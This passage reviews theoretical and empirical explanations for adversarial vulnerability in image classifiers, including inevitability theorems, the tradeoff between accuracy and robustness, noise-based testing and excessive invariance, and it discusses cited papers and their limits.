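Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved limits that apply to all classifiers at once. In their main setting, an image is a point in a cube, with each of its n pixels between 0 and 1. Let U be the highest density of a class, relative to images spread evenly over the cube. If the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to that class, then a random image from the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε, with probability at least

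1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

For a class spread evenly over the cube, U is 1, and a perturbation of length 1 is enough for 99.97% of images. The number of pixels does not appear in the formula. For images the size of MNIST digits, opposite corners of the cube are 28 apart, so a change of length 1 is small by comparison, and even smaller for larger images.

But evenly spread images look like random noise. In real photographs, neighbouring pixels are similar, which concentrates each class in a tiny part of the cube and makes U enormous. If the only restriction on a class were that each of 784 pixels stayed within a particular half of its range, U would already be 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶. The theorem would then guarantee nothing for perturbations shorter than about 9.3, a third of the distance between opposite corners. For L∞ limits on perturbation size, which most experiments use, the guarantee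 on the cube is weak even without this concentration.

Shafahi and colleagues list other ways around their theorems. A classifier could leave most of the cube unlabelled, although an attacker could then push images into the unlabelled region. It could also compress images to fewer dimensions first. Or adversarial examples could exist but be too hard to compute. They conclude that nobody can determine the limit for a real dataset, because the exact distribution of real images is unknown. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* uses the same kind of inequality to prove firmer results about random networks, whose distribution is known.

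Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, described images differently. They assumed that a smooth function turns d random Gaussian numbers into an image, as many image generators do. Let L be the function's Lipschitz constant. If no class contains more than half of the images, the share of images whose label changes within a distance of η is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²)).

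At η = 2L this is 83%. If the images are scaled to the same average length as the random inputs, about √d, then with L = 1 the perturbation is about 20% of an image's length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 allows an L2 change of up to 1.7, or about 6% of a typical image's length, so d would have to be about 1,000 or more for the theorem to imply that most images are vulnerable at that budget.

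Fawzi and colleagues also showed that two accurate classifiers must share adversarial perturbations. If each has an error rate of 1%, a single perturbation of length 2L changes both classifiers' labels for at least 79% of images. This may be another reason adversarial examples transfer between networks.

The theorem also applies to human vision, because "any classifier" includes a person who labels every image correctly. The altered image in the proof is another image from the same generator. If natural images met the assumptions with a large d, tiny changes would often turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another, and people would notice. Fawzi and colleagues accept that either small changes can fool people too, or no smooth generator with many independent inputs describes natural images.

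The evidence on people favours the second option, at least for the perturbations that fool networks. Bartoldson's team still recognised most of the attacked images that had fooled the best CIFAR-10 network. This is good evidence that the images permit a much more robust classifier than any current one, though it doesn't prove that a machine can learn the same task from 50,000 labelled pictures. The inevitability theorems could therefore in principle be an alternative explanation to the three causes, but nobody has shown that they explain why present networks fail.

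### Larger images

Many researchers suspect that networks are fragile because their inputs have so many dimensions. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, cited by Shafahi and colleagues, showed that the Lipschitz constant of an untrained network with random coefficients becomes large in high dimensions. The reason is visible in a single layer, where a unit with d inputs usually starts with random coefficients of about 1/√d to keep its signals at a constant size. The sum of their absolute values, which determines how far an L∞ attacker can shift the signal, is about 0.8√d. This sum is about 22 for an MNIST digit and 310 for an ImageNet picture with 150,528 colour values.

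Training can change these coefficients, so the calculation does not show that large images must remain vulnerable. Shafahi and colleagues tested the role of size by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that enlargement does not change the best possible robustness when the perturbation is scaled to match. If the best classifier for 28 × 28 digits tolerates an L2 perturbation of ε, the best one for 56 × 56 digits tolerates 2ε, and the L2 norm of each digit also doubles.

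Ordinarily trained networks became much more fragile when the digits were enlarged, although the theorem shows that this was not inevitable. After adversarial training, the perturbation they tolerated doubled each time the digits' width doubled, as the theorem allows. Input size therefore worsened the flaws of ordinary training but did not cause fragility by itself. This supports the view that the training objective is at fault. The type of model matters too, because in Tanay and Griffin's experiment with enlarged digits, a linear classifier kept the same tolerance per pixel even without adversarial training.

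Shafahi and colleagues then compared 56 × 56 digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have nearly the same number of input values (3,136 and 3,072). The CIFAR-10 networks were far more fragile, with or without adversarial training. The researchers suggest this is because photographs are more varied, which lowers U and tightens the fundamental limit. That may be part of the reason, but the networks of 2018 were far from that limit on CIFAR-10. Better training on more images has since raised robust accuracy at the usual L∞ budget from below 50% to over 70%.

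### When accuracy and robustness conflict

Even a perfectly trained classifier is fragile if the most accurate way to label unaltered inputs relies on patterns that an attacker can reverse. Tsipras and colleagues (2019) built a simple model of this conflict between accuracy and robustness, using the same kind of data as the earlier example of a non-robust feature. In each input, one number matches the label 90% of the time. Many other numbers are only weakly correlated with the label, but their average almost always predicts it correctly.

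Each weak number averages 0.1 times the label, so an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.2 can make it average −0.1 times the label instead. A positive example whose strong number is right then has exactly the same distribution as an unaltered negative example whose strong number is wrong. No classifier can tell the two apart, so it can label the attacked example correctly only by mislabelling the unaltered one. Unaltered examples with a wrong strong number are nine times rarer than those with a right one. It follows that

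robust accuracy ≤ 9 × clean error.

A classifier with a clean accuracy of 99% has a robust accuracy of at most 9%. A classifier that uses only the strong number has a clean accuracy and a robust accuracy of 90%.

More data, cleaner labels or longer training cannot remove this conflict, because even the best possible classifier has it. Regularisation could make the classifier more robust, but only by reducing its clean accuracy. The model therefore shows how vulnerability could arise without any of the three causes. It also explains why useful but non-robust features, which Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs, can remain in a well-trained network.

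The conflict depends on whether the classes overlap under attack. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes theorems in which adversarial examples follow from ordinary test error from limits that hold even for a classifier with no test error. Researchers calculate the second kind of limit by pairing inputs from different classes that the attacker can make identical. The minimum possible error under attack rises with the share of the data they can pair.

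A classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust if the classes are far enough apart. Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that different classes in standard image datasets are well separated. If any two possible images from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives every input the label of the closest possible image makes no errors, and no perturbation smaller than r can change the label it gives an image.

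This reply shows that a suitable classifier exists, but not that a network can learn it from a limited number of examples. A separation measured on the available images could also shrink if researchers collected many more. Still, results on CIFAR-10 suggest that most of the observed conflict is not fundamental. The most robust network there is only about one percentage point less accurate on clean images than an ordinary one. Robust networks for ImageNet still lose much more accuracy, and the experiments so far cannot show whether this is due to a real conflict or a lack of data and computation.

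### Why random noise seldom finds the errors

A network can pass tests with large amounts of random noise and still fail under a tiny deliberate change. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi and Fawzi, 2015) gave an early theoretical account of this difference. It also proved that when the classes are hard enough to distinguish, even an accurate linear or quadratic classifier cannot be robust.

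Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, calculated how rarely noise succeeds. Suppose that a flat decision boundary passes at a distance ε from an image with n values, and that a tester draws random perturbations from a ball of radius δ around it. The probability that a perturbation crosses the boundary is at most

½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

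A random perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image has, on average, only about 1/55 of its length in any given direction, including the direction of the nearest point on the decision boundary. If the boundary is flat, noise five times as long as the smallest successful attack therefore has a probability below 10⁻²⁷ of crossing it.

Sutton and colleagues measured the effect on real images. For the three smaller datasets, they trained a separate network for each pair of classes. For ImageNet, they used an existing ResNet-50. They looked for a successful attack on each image, then tried 2,000 random perturbations on the images where they had found one. The table shows the results on test images (validation images for ImageNet).

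| Dataset | Vulnerable to attack | Random noise up to 2 times as long succeeds | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion MNIST | 53.0% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |

Noise is a poor way to look for adversarial examples, but it works much better than the formula predicts. For CIFAR-10 and noise ten times as long as the attack's perturbation, the chance that at least one of 2,000 draws crosses a flat boundary is at most about 0.02%, but the observed rate was 41%. Either the boundaries are curved or the attack often missed the closest one. If the true distance were half of what the attack found, a flat boundary could explain the 41%.

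These results explain why ordinary tests do not reveal the vulnerability and why training on noisy images does little to reduce it. Sutton and colleagues found that even large amounts of noise during training barely reduced vulnerability on CIFAR-10, though accuracy fell sharply. However, the formula takes the distance ε as given, so it does not explain why the boundary is so close to the image.

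In one theoretical model, each class fills a ball of radius 1 and the two centres are only 2ε apart. In high dimensions, the balls overlap very little in volume. With ε = 0.05 and 10,000 dimensions, the best classifier misclassifies fewer than two points in a million if the points are spread evenly. Yet typical points lie only about 0.05 from its boundary, so perturbations slightly longer than that fool it almost everywhere. None of the three causes is present, since the classifier is the best possible one for the data. But the model assumes that the classes nearly coincide, and in real image datasets they are well separated.

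### How much of the input space belongs to a class

A classifier must label every possible input, including ones that don't look like anything. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose that networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs because each class takes up far too much of the space of possible inputs. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 90%.

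To sample this set, they started from images of random noise and followed the gradient until the network was confident. They then measured the number of dimensions in which the samples vary, using the participation ratio

(Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ²,

where the λⱼ are the variances along the samples' main directions. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while for the real photographs in a class it was about 10. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it was over 130,000, against about 20 for real photographs. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with descriptions, gave similar results, even for a description made of random letters.

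A set that extends in more dimensions usually comes closer to any given point. In a toy model with ellipsoids in 3,072 dimensions, the average squared distance from a random point to the set fell from about 500 to about 50 as the set's dimension rose from very low to the maximum. But a squared distance of 50 means a distance of about 7, which is about four times the longest perturbation that the usual budget allows. The toy model therefore gives the direction of the effect but doesn't come close to explaining its size.

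Salvatore and colleagues tested their hypothesis on 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The more robust networks had perceptual manifolds of lower dimension, and these were further from random noise images. The ratio was still about 250 for the most robust networks. Almost all the individual samples they looked at resembled noise. Only the classes with the lowest dimensions in the most robust networks produced some recognisable animals, such as a deer from a class with a ratio of 80.

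The correlation does not show that high dimension causes fragility. Adversarial training moves decision boundaries away from the training images, which could lower the dimension as a side effect. The two measurements also overlap. If a tiny change to random noise makes a network confident, the resulting samples are still almost random noise, which varies in nearly every direction. A high participation ratio therefore partly reflects the short distance it is supposed to explain.

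The 90% threshold is a further problem because robust networks typically give the correct class a probability of only 60% to 70%, so reaching 90% is harder for them than for ordinary networks. Rescaling a network's scores would change its perceptual manifolds without changing any of its decisions. One network in the study also reached a robust accuracy of 43% with ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000, so substantial robustness is possible without a low dimension.

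This account describes what a fragile network looks like more than it explains how training produces one, so it can be true alongside the three causes. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that generated images help because they bring the network's classes closer to the real data. The low dimension of real photographs also weakens the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues. If about 20 independent numbers described a class, and the generator had a Lipschitz constant of 1, the theorem would guarantee success on most images only for perturbations nearly half as long as the image.

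Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, also attribute vulnerability to the geometry of a network's classes, but inside its hidden layers. They trained each layer separately to make the labels easy to read from it and to keep the ratio of between-class to within-class distances near a chosen value slightly above 1. On MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10, these networks had similar clean accuracy to ordinary ones and lost less of it under FGSM and random noise.

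The method changes the training objective, which supports the view that the ordinary objective is too weak, and its distance term acts as a regulariser. However, the evidence for robustness is weak, because a network can resist FGSM without being robust, and the hidden units here use tanh, whose gradient almost vanishes for large signals. Testing with AutoAttack would show how much of the gain is real.

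### Changes that a network ignores

A network can also fail by reacting too little to changes in its input. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied inputs that people classify differently but for which a network gives the same output. The differences between these inputs can be large and obvious, so they do not count as adversarial examples in the usual sense.

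Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that can run backwards. It converts an image into an equally long list of numbers without losing any information. A few of these numbers are the class scores, which alone determine the label. The researchers combined the scores from one image with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting images looked like the second image but had exactly the same scores as the first. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, similar to that of a ResNet-18, so it was not an unusually poor classifier. A gradient-based version of the attack had the same effect on an ordinary ResNet-152.

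The concentric spheres show how an accurate classifier can ignore much of its input. Gilmer and colleagues calculated that, with 2,000 input dimensions, a simple classifier could ignore 62% of them and still have an error rate of only about 10⁻¹⁴. An attacker could then move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the ignored dimensions. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a network on two spheres of radius 1 and 10. It was 100% accurate, but they could move points from one sphere to the other without changing its predictions.

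They attribute the failure to the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for predicting the training labels but not for using everything in the image that bears on the label. Once a few features are enough to predict the labels, learning the others does little to lower the loss. More training of the same kind would not change that, and stronger regularisation could make it worse by making the network less sensitive to meaningful changes as well as meaningless ones.

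Jacobsen and colleagues also propose a different training objective as the remedy. They train a second classifier to predict the label from the numbers that the network ignores, and train the network to make this impossible. They prove that, under certain assumptions about how an attacker may alter the data, the class scores then retain all the information about the label.
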